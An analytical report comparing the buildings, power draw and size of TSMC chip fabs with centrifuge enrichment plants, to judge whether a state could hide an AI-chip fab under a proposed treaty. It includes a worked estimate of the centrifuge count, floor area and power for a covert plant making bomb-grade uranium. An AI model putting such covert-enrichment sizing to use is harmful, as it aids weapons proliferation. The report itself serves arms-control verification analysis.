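# The physical footprint of a leading-edge chip fab and of a centrifuge enrichment plant

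## What the two plants do and which examples are compared

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A centrifuge enrichment plant takes uranium and raises its share of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels reactors and nuclear weapons. Governments treat the products of both as strategic. The plants differ greatly in floor area, power and water use, waste and construction time. If states agreed to limit the production of AI chips, these differences would affect whether a participating state could run an undeclared fab, as some states have run undeclared enrichment plants.

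Such agreements exist so far only as drafts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, contains a full treaty text. Under Article VI, an international technical body would monitor the plants that make AI chips, and production would stop wherever monitoring proved infeasible. A council that starts with the United States and China could also cap the number of AI chips made each year. The paper draws much of its precedent from the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear plants.

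Scher and colleagues judge the chip supply chain "hard to clandestinely replicate" and call building chip-making capacity "a lengthy and conspicuous process". Their reasons are mostly about suppliers. One company, ASML, makes all the machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest chip patterns, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips for AI. These reasons are weaker if a state builds its own supply chain, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge China has begun to do. Detection would then depend more on the plant's size and what goes in and out of it.

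The nuclear record gives some reason for doubt. Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow was not publicly known until September 2009. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan in November 2026, even though Iran had declared it 17 months earlier. War as well as secrecy contributed to this, since bombing began on the day the inspectors had planned to visit.

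### How a fab makes chips

A fab buys blank wafers and builds circuits on them layer by layer. NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024), a review by the US standards agency that administers federal chip subsidies, describes the main steps:

1. Deposition lays a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer.
2. A coating of photoresist, which reacts to light, goes over the film.
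3. Lithography projects ultraviolet light onto the resist in a precise pattern and breaks it down where the light falls.
4. Etching removes material through the openings and leaves a three-dimensional pattern of channels.
5. Implantation fires ions into parts of the pattern to tune how they conduct electricity.

The fab cleans and rinses the wafer between steps, then repeats the cycle for the next layer. A leading-edge processor has dozens of patterned layers, so a wafer spends months moving back and forth among the same tools. TSMC sells the finished wafers whole, and other firms usually cut them into chips and package them.

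A fab needs clean air and pure water because the features it prints are so small. A dust particle a tenth of a micrometre across is invisible, but it is wider than the finest features on an advanced chip and can ruin the circuit it lands on. Fabs therefore process wafers in a cleanroom, where fans continuously push filtered air past them. Water can also contaminate the wafers, because each wet step ends in a rinse and tap water would leave behind minerals and metal ions that change how the silicon conducts. Fabs instead rinse with ultrapure water, which they make on site by removing almost all impurities.

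A fab also needs a wide variety of equipment and chemicals. An etching tool cannot deposit a film, and a tool that deposits tungsten cannot be used for an insulating layer, so a fab needs machines for every type of step, along with instruments to check the results. A high-volume plant needs many copies of each so that wafers do not have to wait. NIST groups the chemicals into acids and bases for etching and cleaning, specialty gases that carry elements such as arsenic or tungsten to the wafer, organic solvents, and metal compounds for the electrical connections.

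### How centrifuges enrich uranium

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and most nuclear weapons need more than 90 percent. The two isotopes are chemically identical for this purpose, so a centrifuge separates them by their difference in mass.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Environmental Impact Statement for the Proposed National Enrichment Facility* outlines the process. Operators heat uranium hexafluoride, a solid at room temperature, into a gas and feed it into a cylinder that spins very fast inside a vacuum casing. The heavier molecules concentrate towards the wall, while the lighter ones stay nearer the axis. A gentle circulation along the cylinder increases this small separation, making the gas at one end slightly richer in uranium-235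 than at the other. Pipes draw off the two streams separately.

A single centrifuge enriches the gas too little and handles too little of it, so operators pipe centrifuges together in a cascade. Connecting them in series raises the enrichment, and connecting them in parallel raises the flow. A full cascade in a commercial plant holds hundreds of centrifuges.

A centrifuge cascade is one kind of machine repeated many times, with gas flowing through it in a continuous stream. Habib observed in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (2007) that the technology is very modular, so a state can add capacity gradually. It can also stop at a small plant. A fab, by contrast, needs every type of tool in its process to make any chips.

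### Separative work and the 1,000-machine plant

The capacity of an enrichment plant is a number of separative work units (SWU) per year. An SWU is not a quantity of uranium or of energy. It measures how thoroughly a plant has sorted a mixture into a richer part and a poorer part, and it rests on a value function:

V(e) = (2e − 1) ln[e / (1 − e)]

where e is the fraction of uranium-235. The function is zero for an even mixture and rises towards either pure isotope. To find the separative work, multiply the value of each stream by its mass, add up the two streams that leave the plant and subtract the one that entered.

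Habib worked an example that sets the scale for a covert plant. The aim is 25 kg a year of uranium enriched to 90 percent, which is enough for a first-generation implosion bomb. The feed is natural uranium at 0.711 percent, and the waste stream, known as tails, still holds 0.32 percent. Each kilogram of product then requires

(0.90 − 0.0032) / (0.00711 − 0.0032) ≈ 229 kg

of natural uranium and leaves about 228 kg of tails. The value function comes to 1.76 for the product, 5.705 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the work per kilogram is

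1.76 + (228.4 × 5.705) − (229.4 × 4.869) ≈ 188 SWU.

Habib's own figure is 190, a difference of about 1 percent that comes down to rounding. Twenty-five kilograms at 190 SWU each make 4,750 SWU. The machine in the example is the P-2, a Pakistani type with a capacity of about 5 SWU a year, and 4,750 divided by 5 is 950, or roughly 1,000 machines. (Readers who check the sum against Habib's notes should beware of a misprint: one note gives the feed and tails fractions ten times too small.)

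This estimate assumes that only about 5 percent of capacity is needed to cover breakdowns, which is optimistic for a new and secret operation. By Habib's estimate, a plant that started with reactor-grade uranium, at 4.4 percent enrichment, would need only about 300 machines, because most of the sorting takes place at low enrichment, where there is the most material to process. But that plant would need a supply of enriched uranium from somewhere else.

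A civilian customer needs far more enrichment work, which Habib puts at about 110,000 SWU a year for a large, one-gigawatt power reactor. A plant with 1,000 P-2 machines would take 22 years to do that work. A bomb programme can therefore be tiny by the standards of the nuclear fuel industry, which is much of the reason it is hard to find.

### The reference plants

The main fab example is Arizona phase 1, the first of TSMC's fabs in Phoenix. This commercial plant makes logic chips of the generations sold as "4 nanometre" and "5 nanometre", names that no longer correspond to any single dimension on the chip. It is a good example because most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, as Scher and colleagues note. It is also typical of TSMC's fabs, since the company has copied the design as closely as it can from Fab 18 in Tainan. NIST based its estimates of the Arizona site's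 resource use on observations of that older plant.

A fab's size is usually measured in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter production. When TSMC announced the Arizona project in May 2020, it planned a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported in July that the first fab was raising its output and contributing to profits. AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) counts only deliveries to Apple. Assuming a wafer yields about 500 usable phone-sized processors, 100 million chips take 200,000 wafers a year, or about 17,000 a month. This rough estimate is close enough to the planned capacity to make 20,000 a fair working number.

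The commercial enrichment example is the plant near Eunice, New Mexico, which the European enrichment company Urenco now runs. The comparison uses the design that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed before construction. It has six cascade halls, each with eight cascades and a capacity of up to 545,000 SWU a year. Together the halls could provide up to 3.27 million SWU a year, enough for about 30 large reactors by Habib's figure.

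Fordow is the example of a real plant that a state built in secret. It lies in a tunnel complex on a military base near Qom. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, reports that the plant was originally designed for up to 2,976 centrifuges in 16 cascades, split between two halls. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant* identifies the centrifuges as IR-1s, Iran's first-generation model.

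Fordow's original design had three times as many machines as Habib's example, but not three times the output. NTI cites a Federation of American Scientists estimate that 3,000 such centrifuges would need 90 years to enrich one year's fuel for a standard reactor. At Habib's figure of 110,000 SWU for that fuel, the whole plant would produce about 1,200 SWU a year, or 0.4 per machine. Habib's table lists the Pakistani P-1, from which the IR-1 descends, at 1 to 3 SWU. Machine counts are therefore a poor guide to capacity, since the same hall could be rated at 1,200 to 9,000 SWU depending on the figure used. The 2015 nuclear agreement later cut Fordow to 1,044 centrifuges and barred it from enriching uranium. Iran resumed enrichment there in 2019 and began installing newer machines in 2021.

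Fordow no longer operates, as far as anyone outside Iran can tell. The United States bombed it in June 2025. The first commercial satellite images showed six holes in the mountain. Experts quoted in ThePrint's *Post-US strike satellite images show ‘severe damage’ to Fordow, but experts disagree* thought the centrifuges might be gone but could not confirm it. By September the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, had concluded from IAEA reports that the attacks had destroyed or disabled every installed centrifuge at Iran's three enrichment sites, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The Jerusalem Post, citing the same group's analysis, reported that a second round of strikes in 2026 did little further damage to these sites. Satellite images described in Ynet's *Iran’s 'insurance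 policy'?* (2026) showed little movement at Fordow as of July.

On 19 November 2026, Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) that Iran had still not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites. The evidence for Fordow's destruction is strong, but it is based on overhead observation and inference.

The 1,000-machine plant of Habib's calculation completes the set. It is hypothetical, and useful because its size follows from a stated purpose.

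### Comparing like with like

Comparing Arizona phase 1 with Fordow, the best-known hidden enrichment plant, is not a fair test of whether a fab can be hidden. TSMC built the Arizona fab to supply a world market at a competitive cost and had no reason to keep it small. Iran built Fordow to do a limited job out of sight. Part of any difference between the two plants reflects those aims rather than what it takes to make chips or enrich uranium.

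Judging an industry by a single plant can be misleading. The New Mexico enrichment plant is designed for nearly 700 times the capacity that Habib's bomb-a-year plant requires. Fordow shows that an enrichment plant can be small enough to conceal, but an analyst who knew only the New Mexico plant might well conclude otherwise. Anyone who reasons about secret fabs from Arizona phase 1 alone risks the same mistake.

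The Arizona plant is probably far larger than a cheating state would want. About 60 chips the size of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, fit on one wafer. If half of them worked, 100,000 chips would take some 3,300 wafers, or five days of wafer starts at 20,000 a month. A state willing to take a year would need under 300 wafers a month, provided a fab that small can function at all. It might also settle for older technology. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts any chip made on a 28-nanometre process or better as advanced.

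So each technology needs two sizes. Arizona phase 1 should be compared with the New Mexico plant because both serve commercial customers at full scale, so differences between them more closely reflect the nature of the work. The 1,000-machine plant should be compared with the smallest fab that could still make a useful number of AI chips, and this is the comparison that matters for concealment. The match is imperfect because 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium is a natural threshold, being enough for a bomb, while no single number of chips marks the point at which a violation becomes dangerous. The size of the minimum fab therefore depends on a judgement about how many AI chips would be dangerous.

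## Buildings, cleanrooms and centrifuge halls

At full commercial scale, the production floors of the two plants are close in size. One of TSMC's large fabs has about 58,000 square metres of cleanroom, and the three buildings that hold the centrifuges in the New Mexico design have about 38,000 square metres of floor. The plants differ more in what surrounds those floors. A cleanroom needs several storeys of equipment to keep its air clean and its floor still, while a centrifuge hall is a fairly ordinary industrial room. States have built working centrifuge halls with less than a twentieth of the TSMC cleanroom's area.

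### A fab from top to bottom

Air in a fab circulates in a vertical loop, which accounts for much of the building's height. The plenum, a large empty chamber under the roof, supplies air to the cleanroom ceiling, where fans blow it down through fine filters. The air sinks past the tools, carrying loose particles with it, and leaves through perforated floor tiles. It then passes through a grid of holes in a thick concrete slab into the subfab, which is one or more floors of pumps, gas treatment equipment, chemical lines and power supplies. From there it passes cooling coils and rises through shafts at the side of the building to the plenum. The fab recirculates most of its air because air that has already been filtered is far cleaner than air from outside.

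Many fab tools have their supporting machines roughly underneath them, on the floor below. Vacuum pumps, for example, are kept out of the cleanroom because they give off heat, vibration and particles, but they sit close to their tools because a long pipe would weaken their suction. This also lets technicians repair the pumps without entering the cleanroom.

TSMC (2022) gives the cleanroom area of Fab 18, the model for Arizona, as 58,000 square metres in each of eight phases, about double the size of a standard logic fab. TSMC (2024) makes the same comparison for each of its Arizona fabs, so 58,000 square metres is a fair estimate for Arizona phase 1, though it may be somewhat high. TSMC (2018) expected the first three phases of Fab 18 to make more than a million wafers a year in total, or about 28,000 a month each. Arizona phase 1 had a planned capacity of 20,000 a month, which would need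 only about 42,000 square metres at the same output per square metre.

The volume of the cleanroom depends on its height. Assume a ceiling at 5 metres, which leaves room above the tools for the rails that carry wafers. The cleanroom then holds

58,000 m² × 5 m = 290,000 m³

of air. The airflow is the area of the filters multiplied by the speed of the air leaving them. Assume that filters cover 25 percent of the ceiling and that air leaves them at 0.4 metres per second:

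58,000 m² × 0.25 × 0.4 m/s = 5,800 m³/s

About 7 tonnes of air move through the cleanroom every second, enough to replace all its air every 50 seconds. Moving it takes a lot of electricity.

The share of the ceiling that filters cover is the weakest of these assumptions. Older fabs moved wafers in open carriers and needed very clean air everywhere, so filters could fill the whole ceiling. At that coverage, the flow would be 23,200 cubic metres a second, with a complete change of air every 12 or 13 seconds. Modern fabs keep wafers in sealed pods between steps, so the air in the room can be less clean than the air inside the pods and tools.

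If the plenum and roof structure take up 7 metres, the raised floor and slab 2 metres, and a two-level subfab 12 metres, the total height including the cleanroom is 26 metres. The cleanroom and the parts of the building directly above and below it would then enclose about 1.5 million cubic metres, of which the cleanroom itself would take up less than a fifth. Real heights could easily differ from these by several metres, but TSMC's own floor areas also show that most of a fab is not cleanroom. The 2018 plan for Fab 18 had 950,000 square metres of floor, including just over 160,000 square metres of cleanroom, a ratio of nearly six to one.

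### Why the cleanroom floor is wide and stiff

Each layer of a chip must line up with the one beneath it to within a few nanometres, so a lithography machine can tolerate hardly any movement. Engineers usually state the limit for a floor as a velocity. For a steady vibration, the distance moved is

x = v / (2πf)

where v is the velocity and f is the frequency. Assume a limit of 3 micrometres per second, close to the strictest of the general criteria that designers use. At 10 cycles a second, the floor then moves by 3 / (2π × 10), or about 0.05 micrometres. A person standing on it would feel nothing. Yet 0.05 micrometres is 50 nanometres, still many times the alignment error that a leading-edge chip allows.

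The most sensitive tools stand on their own isolators, which absorb most of the remaining vibration. Isolators work well against fast vibration but poorly against slow swaying, so the building has to limit the swaying. A floor's movement under a given force is inversely proportional to its stiffness, so a stiff floor, such as a deep slab on closely spaced columns, moves less when a person walks past or a machine starts up. Designers also keep chillers and compressors off the cleanroom's structure by putting them in another building or on separate foundations.

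These requirements favour a wide building over a tall one. Upper storeys sway more than lower ones, and every cleanroom level needs its own plenum above and subfab below, so a second level adds far more than one storey. Some chipmakers still stack their cleanrooms where land is scarce.

A large continuous floor also eases traffic inside the fab. Vehicles on overhead rails carry each pod through hundreds of stops, and on a single floor they can reach any tool directly. Lifts or narrow passages between rooms would create queues. The owner can also rearrange the tools when the process changes. On one level, 58,000 square metres would form a square about 240 metres on each side.

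### The site around a fab

Much of a fab's equipment stands outside the main building. At TSMC's Arizona site, NIST lists a central utility plant, an electrical building, a water treatment building called the Water Resource Center, a chemical building, a system for bulk specialty gases and a hazardous waste building. Workers change into cleanroom suits in a separate gown building, which the first two fabs share along with a warehouse. Two suppliers were building their own bulk gas plants at the western end of the site. TSMC also planned a second water plant to recycle the fabs' wastewater. The company's wastewater permit requires that plant to operate by June 2028.

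TSMC bought 1,129 acres (about 457 hectares) in 2020. In January 2026 it bought another 902 acres for $197.25 million at an auction where it was the only bidder (Gass, 2026, *Sold to the Only Bidder*). CoStar News reported that the company now plans six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre on the combined land.

These areas overstate what a fab needs. TSMC's plots in Taiwan are much tighter, and they agree closely with one another:

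- The original plan for Fab 18 put three phases on 42 hectares, or 14 hectares each.
- Fab 22 in Kaohsiung, which makes 2-nanometre chips, has about 79 hectares for five phases, or just under 16 each. The TSMC release that SemiWiki carried in March 2025 gives its planned cleanroom area as 280,000 square metres, or 56,000 per phase.
- A further fab planned for Tainan has a site of 15.46 hectares, as the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Production facilities and related equipment take up about 8 hectares of that. Roads and disaster prevention take 3.56, green space about 3.2 and administrative buildings 0.7.

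The original Arizona site averages about 150 hectares for each of its first three fabs, ten times as much. Desert land was available in large blocks, and TSMC wanted room to expand. It also obtained a 2,500-foot buffer to keep noise away from houses. The site's stormwater channel, on a strip just north of TSMC's land, covers 53 acres (about 21 hectares) according to NIST. That is more than the entire plot for the new fab in Tainan.

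A modern fab with its support buildings can therefore fit on about 15 hectares. This is a better minimum than the Arizona figure for judging whether a site could hold one, although it is still the area for a commercial plant of TSMC's usual size.

### What a centrifuge hall needs

A centrifuge hall needs less environmental control than a fab, mainly a steady temperature. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a temperature difference along the rotor drives the circulation that strengthens the separation. Daily swings in room temperature would disturb that difference in many machines at once. In the New Mexico design, a steel frame with insulated panels encloses each cascade hall and keeps its temperature constant. The hall is fairly close to a well-insulated, air-conditioned warehouse and has nothing resembling a fab's plenum.

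A centrifuge hall needs a firm floor because the rotors spin fast and pipes connect the machines. At the New Mexico plant, the centrifuges stand on precast concrete mounts. The floors also meet a flatness standard because, according to the *NEF Safety Analysis Report* (2004), part of the plant's licensing documents, flat floors make it easier to move assembled centrifuges. Unlike a lithography machine, a centrifuge hall does not have to hold a beam of light steady to within nanometres.

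A centrifuge hall does not need air as clean as a fab's. Dust in a fab can land on a wafer's exposed circuits, but the uranium gas in the hall stays sealed inside the machines and pipes.

An enrichment plant may also have a cleanroom. Because a centrifuge runs in a vacuum, contamination inside the casing would harm its performance. The New Mexico design therefore calls for assembly in ISO Class 5 conditions, which permit at most 3,520 particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic metre of air. Many fab cleanrooms work to a similar standard, but the enrichment plant has to meet it only in the assembly area, and only while workers are assembling centrifuges. The whole assembly building, including storage and offices, has about 11,400 square metres of floor space.

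Centrifuges can also be assembled away from where they enrich uranium. According to The Algemeiner's *Tunnel Complex at Natanz Nuclear Facility in Iran ‘Deeper Than Expected’* (2022), Iran had an assembly centre in a surface building at Natanz, its main enrichment site, until an event in July 2020 destroyed it.

### The commercial enrichment plant

The New Mexico design has three identical separations buildings, each 170 metres long, 67.9 metres wide and 13 metres high. Each contains two cascade halls, an area for handling uranium hexafluoride and three floors of pipework, pumps, cabinets and ventilation. The handling area takes up a quarter of the ground floor. Together the three buildings have 38,190 square metres of floor space and enclose about 450,000 cubic metres. That is less than a third of the volume estimated for a single TSMC fab.

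Several support buildings are nearly as large as the separations buildings. The building where uranium cylinders arrive and leave is 246 metres long and 13 metres high. Adding the assembly building, the technical services building, the sampling area and the utility building brings the total floor area to about 74,000 square metres, excluding offices and security posts. Under the 2018 plan, one phase of Fab 18 has more than 300,000 square metres.

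The main buildings in New Mexico would cover about 64,000 square metres of ground, and those of a planned French-owned plant would cover about the same area. Nuclear Engineering International's *IKE enrichment ER filed* gives the initial concept for Orano's American project a footprint of 750,000 square feet (70,000 square metres), similar to the company's plant at Tricastin in France.

The New Mexico site covers 220 hectares, and the design sets aside up to 73 of them for structures and an outdoor pad for uranium cylinders. The main buildings and a full-sized pad would cover only about 15 hectares, almost the same as the plot of a Taiwanese fab. Site area therefore does little to distinguish the two industries. Building volume and the amount of equipment around the buildings distinguish them better.

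The concrete walls and roofs are partly for nuclear safety. The safety report requires the separations buildings to be "missile resistant", which in nuclear engineering usually means able to withstand debris thrown by a storm or an explosion. North Korea's plants suggest that centrifuges can run in much lighter buildings.

### Halls built by Iran and North Korea

In *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, Albright, Pabian and Stricker (2019) studied drawings of Fordow from the Iranian nuclear archive, which Israel seized in 2018. They report that the planned centrifuge hall is a single tunnel 250 metres long and 13 metres wide, an area of 3,250 square metres. Planners also considered layouts 10 and 12 metres wide. The plant's two "halls" are two groups of eight cascades in this tunnel, and it is unclear whether a wall ever stood between them.

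The drawings predate 2004, and the finished tunnel differs from them in places. When inspectors first visited in October 2009, Iranian workers were still cutting rock to enlarge one of the areas where uranium enters the cascades. But the overall plan is largely accurate. Albright and Pabian (2018), in *It Fits! Qom Site Layout*, laid an archive drawing over satellite images and found that it matched the tunnel entrances. The long side of the hall appears to run parallel to the mountain's ridge, which would keep the rock above it about equally thick along its whole length.

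Euronews (2025) put Fordow roughly 80 metres underground, while a CNN report carried by KVIA gave 80 to 90 metres for the main halls. The CNN report also cited an estimate that the largest American bunker-busting bomb reaches about 60 metres. Iran chose the depth for protection, as it does not affect how well centrifuges work. The archive drawings also show traps in the tunnels to catch blast and debris from bombs at the entrances.

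The main halls at Natanz are much shallower and larger. The Algemeiner, citing the Institute for Science and International Security, places them only eight metres below ground. NTI's *Fuel Enrichment Plant (FEP)* describes three large underground buildings, two of them designed as cascade halls for 50,000 centrifuges. Iran never filled them, and before the strikes of June 2025 it had installed over 18,400 machines underground and about 700 above ground, according to the Institute's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes*.

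North Korea put its known enrichment plants in ordinary-looking buildings on the surface. The main building at Kangson, near Pyongyang, measures about 50 by 115 metres on the outside. A newer building at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex, measures about 48 by 120 metres. Both sets of measurements come from satellite images in *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS considers the Yongbyon building a likely enrichment plant, though nobody from outside the country had confirmed that when the report was written. The building has two storeys, a steel frame and a shallow roof. The wall around it is about 603 metres long and encloses about 2.3 hectares if the enclosure is roughly square.

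In the North Korean buildings at Yongbyon and Kangson, centrifuges take up less than half of the space, and offices and support rooms surround the centrifuge hall. Lair and Lewis (2025), in *Suspect Enrichment Facility in the DPRK*, measured the hall in the new Yongbyon building at about 95 by 24 metres, or 2,280 square metres. They give the Kangson hall as 2,604 square metres and estimate, partly from photographs that North Korea published of Kim Jong Un's visits, that it holds 3,936 centrifuges.

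Hall size, like the number of machines, is a poor guide to output unless an analyst also knows the type of machine. By Lair and Lewis's estimate, Kangson produces about 6 SWU a year per square metre of hall. The New Mexico design comes to about 86 SWU per square metre of separations building, even though that area includes space for uranium handling and piping. Urenco's machines do far more work than North Korea's copies of an old design.

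### The 1,000-machine plant, and a fab in a tunnel

These halls give a rough size for the 1,000-machine plant. Kangson has about 0.7 square metres of hall per centrifuge, and the second hall at Yongbyon has 0.5. If North Korea packed the new Yongbyon hall as tightly as Lair and Lewis think possible, the figure would fall to about 0.4. At these densities, a thousand machines would need between 400 and 700 square metres, and 500 is a reasonable middle value. By early 2014 Fordow had about 2,700 centrifuges, or 1.2 square metres each if the hall matched the drawings, so a plant with Fordow's spacing might need 1,200 square metres.

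A hall of 500 square metres is slightly larger than a basketball court. A complete building would also need space for feeding in the uranium, drawing off the product, electrical equipment and staff. The building at Kangson covers 2.2 times the area of its hall, and the same ratio would give the small plant a footprint of about 1,100 square metres, smaller than many supermarkets.

Centrifuges stand in rows, so they fit well in a long, narrow tunnel, and engineers can dig one 13 metres wide through rock without an unusually wide roof span. A fab's cleanroom fits badly in a tunnel of that shape. At 13 metres wide, 58,000 square metres of cleanroom would need a tunnel almost 4.5 kilometres long, with a plenum and a subfab along its entire length. Several parallel tunnels would shorten the distance but break up the floor that the wafers have to cross. A full-sized underground fab would therefore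 need a far larger excavation than Fordow and have a poor layout for making chips, although this evidence does not show that one is impossible.

"Measured" figures in the table are either owners' figures for existing plants and land or dimensions that analysts took from images. "Planned" figures come from design documents or announced plans, and "estimated" figures depend on an assumption. Production floor means the cleanroom, the centrifuge hall or, for New Mexico, the three separations buildings. The volumes are based on assumed heights of 26 metres for the fabs, 5 metres for Iran's underground halls, and 10 metres for the North Korean buildings and the 1,000-machine plant. The 10-metre figure is the height of New Mexico's two-storey technical services building. The Natanz figures are minimums, calculated for 50,000 machines at Kangson's spacing.

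| Plant | Production floor (m²) | Enclosed volume (m³) | Site area (hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 18, one phase | 58,000 (measured) | 1.5 million (estimated) | 14 (planned) |
| Fab 22, one phase | 56,000 (planned) | 1.5 million (estimated) | 16 (planned) |
| Arizona phase 1 | 58,000 (estimated) | 1.5 million (estimated) | 457, for the original three-fab site (measured) |
| New Mexico plant | 38,190 (planned) | 450,000 (planned) | 220 (planned) |
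| Natanz, two main halls | at least 33,000 (estimated) | at least 165,000 (estimated) | no figure |
| Fordow, main hall | 3,250 (planned) | 16,000 (estimated) | no figure |
| Kangson | 2,604 (measured) | 58,000 (estimated) | 0.6, building only (measured) |
| New Yongbyon building | 2,280 (measured) | 58,000 (estimated) | 2.3 (estimated) |
| 1,000-machine plant | 500 (estimated) | 11,000 (estimated) | 0.1, building only (estimated) |

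## Electricity demand and waste heat

Arizona phase 1 would draw about 119 megawatts (MW) of electricity at full production, according to a US government planning figure. The New Mexico enrichment plant is designed to use about 30 MW, and the 1,000-machine plant would need about 0.2 MW, roughly what a large supermarket uses. The fab would need about 600 times as much power as the 1,000-machine plant, which could enrich enough uranium for a bomb a year, but only about four times as much as the commercial plant in New Mexico.

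### Planned and actual use at TSMC

NIST expects each of the first three Arizona fabs to use 2.85 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity a day at full production. Dividing by 24 hours gives the average load:

2,850 MWh / 24 h ≈ 119 MW

The three fabs together would average about 356 MW. Each would also burn 14,160 therms of natural gas a day, releasing about 415 megawatt-hours of heat, or another 17 MW per fab. (NIST's total of 42,318 therms for three fabs works out at 14,106 each, so one of the two figures probably has two digits swapped.) Some exhaust-cleaning equipment runs on fuel, including thermal oxidisers, which burn off solvent vapours.

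The electricity figure may be too high for phase 1. NIST gives the same number for all three fabs, although they would make different generations of chips and their water use would rise from one to the next. The figure looks like a planning value taken from Fab 18, where TSMC expected each phase to make about 28,000 wafers a month. If 119 MW is right for that output and electricity use is proportional to output, a fab making 20,000 wafers a month would need 85 MW. The actual reduction would be smaller, because a cleanroom uses electricity to move air however many wafers pass through it.

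Fabs also become more energy-efficient as a process matures. According to the Taiwan Climate Action Network, the energy efficiency of TSMC's 5-nanometre process had improved by a factor of 1.6 by its fifth year of volume production. The improvement cut electricity use per unit of output by nearly 40 percent but fell short of the company's target of doubling efficiency in five years.

TSMC's company-wide figures imply that its Arizona site used at most about 2.8 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. The *2025 Sustainability Report* gives the company's renewable electricity use as 5.78 TWh, or 20.1 percent of the total. Total use was therefore about 28.8 TWh, an average load of 3,300 MW. Renewable sources supplied 11.4 percent of the electricity at the Taiwanese fabs and all of it at the overseas subsidiaries, which include Arizona. For both shares to be right, the Taiwanese sites must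 have used about 26 TWh and the overseas sites about 2.8 TWh.

The Taiwanese figure is consistent with an outside estimate. TrendForce's *TSMC’s EUV Program Cuts Peak Power 44%* (2025) puts the company at about 9 percent of Taiwan's electricity use, which is roughly 285 TWh a year. The overseas figure also covers fabs in China, Japan and Washington state. Phase 1 at its full planned load would use 1.04 TWh a year, more than a third of the overseas total. This makes NIST's figure plausible but does not confirm it.

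### Where a fab's electricity goes

NIST gives only a total for each fab. The table below divides the 119 MW using round-number assumptions about the equipment, so it shows rough proportions rather than metered use.

| Use | Estimated load (MW) | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Chillers | 20 | Each unit of electricity moves five units of heat |
| Vacuum pumps | 9 | 3,000 pumps at 3 kW each |
| Water treatment | 8 | 18,000 m³ a day at 10 kWh per m³ |
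| EUV scanners | 7 | Six machines at 1.2 MW each |
| Cleanroom fans | 2 | 5,800 m³ of air a second, 150 pascals of resistance, 50 percent efficiency |
| Everything else | 73 | Remainder |

Most of the remaining electricity powers the hundreds of other process tools, such as etchers, furnaces and deposition chambers. The rest runs exhaust fans, compresses air and conditions outdoor air.

An EUV scanner uses more power than any other single tool because it makes its light so inefficiently. A powerful laser vaporises droplets of tin into a plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet light, and the mirrors that guide this light absorb most of it before it reaches the wafer. But a fab does not need many scanners. Assume that each wafer has 14 layers printed with EUV and that one scanner can expose 45,000 wafer layers a month. Then 20,000 wafers a month require

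20,000 × 14 / 45,000 ≈ 6 scanners,

which draw about 6 percent of the fab's power.

TSMC is trying to reduce that share. According to TrendForce, an energy-saving programme cut the scanners' instantaneous power by 44 percent, but a pilot reduced a scanner's annual use by only about 8 percent, so the deeper cut seems to apply only part of the time. TSMC expects the programme to save 190 GWh in total by 2030, less than 1 percent of its electricity use in one year.

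Savings elsewhere are larger. The 2,141 measures that TSMC carried out in 2025 save about 900 GWh a year, nearly as much as phase 1 would use. A project with 11 equipment suppliers to make process tools more efficient saves 460 GWh a year, which is consistent with the large share that remains for ordinary tools in the table.

The fans would use about 1.7 MW, a small share of the fab's demand but more than eight times that of the whole 1,000-machine centrifuge plant. If filters covered the entire ceiling, as in some older fabs, the fans would need about 7 MW.

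### Why the load hardly varies

Fabs run day and night because the tools cost too much to leave idle. Stopping the tools is also slow and expensive, since vacuum chambers, furnaces and lasers need time to stabilize again. A brief power cut can ruin the wafers inside them. The cleanroom's fans have to run even when no wafers are moving.

Weather changes the load a little. If outdoor air replaces a tenth of the air circulating through the cleanroom, the chillers must cool 580 cubic metres of outdoor air a second. Cooling it by 20 degrees on a hot Phoenix afternoon removes about 14 MW of heat and takes about 3 MW of electricity, less than 3 percent of the fab's load.

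TSMC's own generation barely reduces the power the site draws from the grid. NIST describes solar panels over about 4,000 parking spaces, with an estimated output of 14.5 MW. At full output they would supply 4 percent of the three fabs' demand, and they would supply nothing at night. The local utility, Arizona Public Service, planned diesel generators as emergency backup for phase 2.

Centrifuge plants have an equally steady load because their machines spin day and night. For the New Mexico design, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives an average load of 30.3 million volt-amperes and a peak of 32 million, so the average is 95 percent of the peak. (Volt-amperes measure the current a plant draws at a given voltage, and the figure is slightly higher than the same load in watts.) A flat load is therefore a sign of continuous industry in general, and the size of the load is a better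 indicator of which kind of plant it is.

### Energy per separative work unit

Habib gives each P-2 centrifuge a power requirement of 200 watts, so 1,000 of them draw 200 kilowatts. Over a year one machine uses 1,752 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and performs 5 SWU:

0.2 kW × 8,760 h / 5 SWU ≈ 350 kWh per SWU

This counts only the centrifuges. Cooling, lighting and the equipment that feeds in and collects the uranium would add to it.

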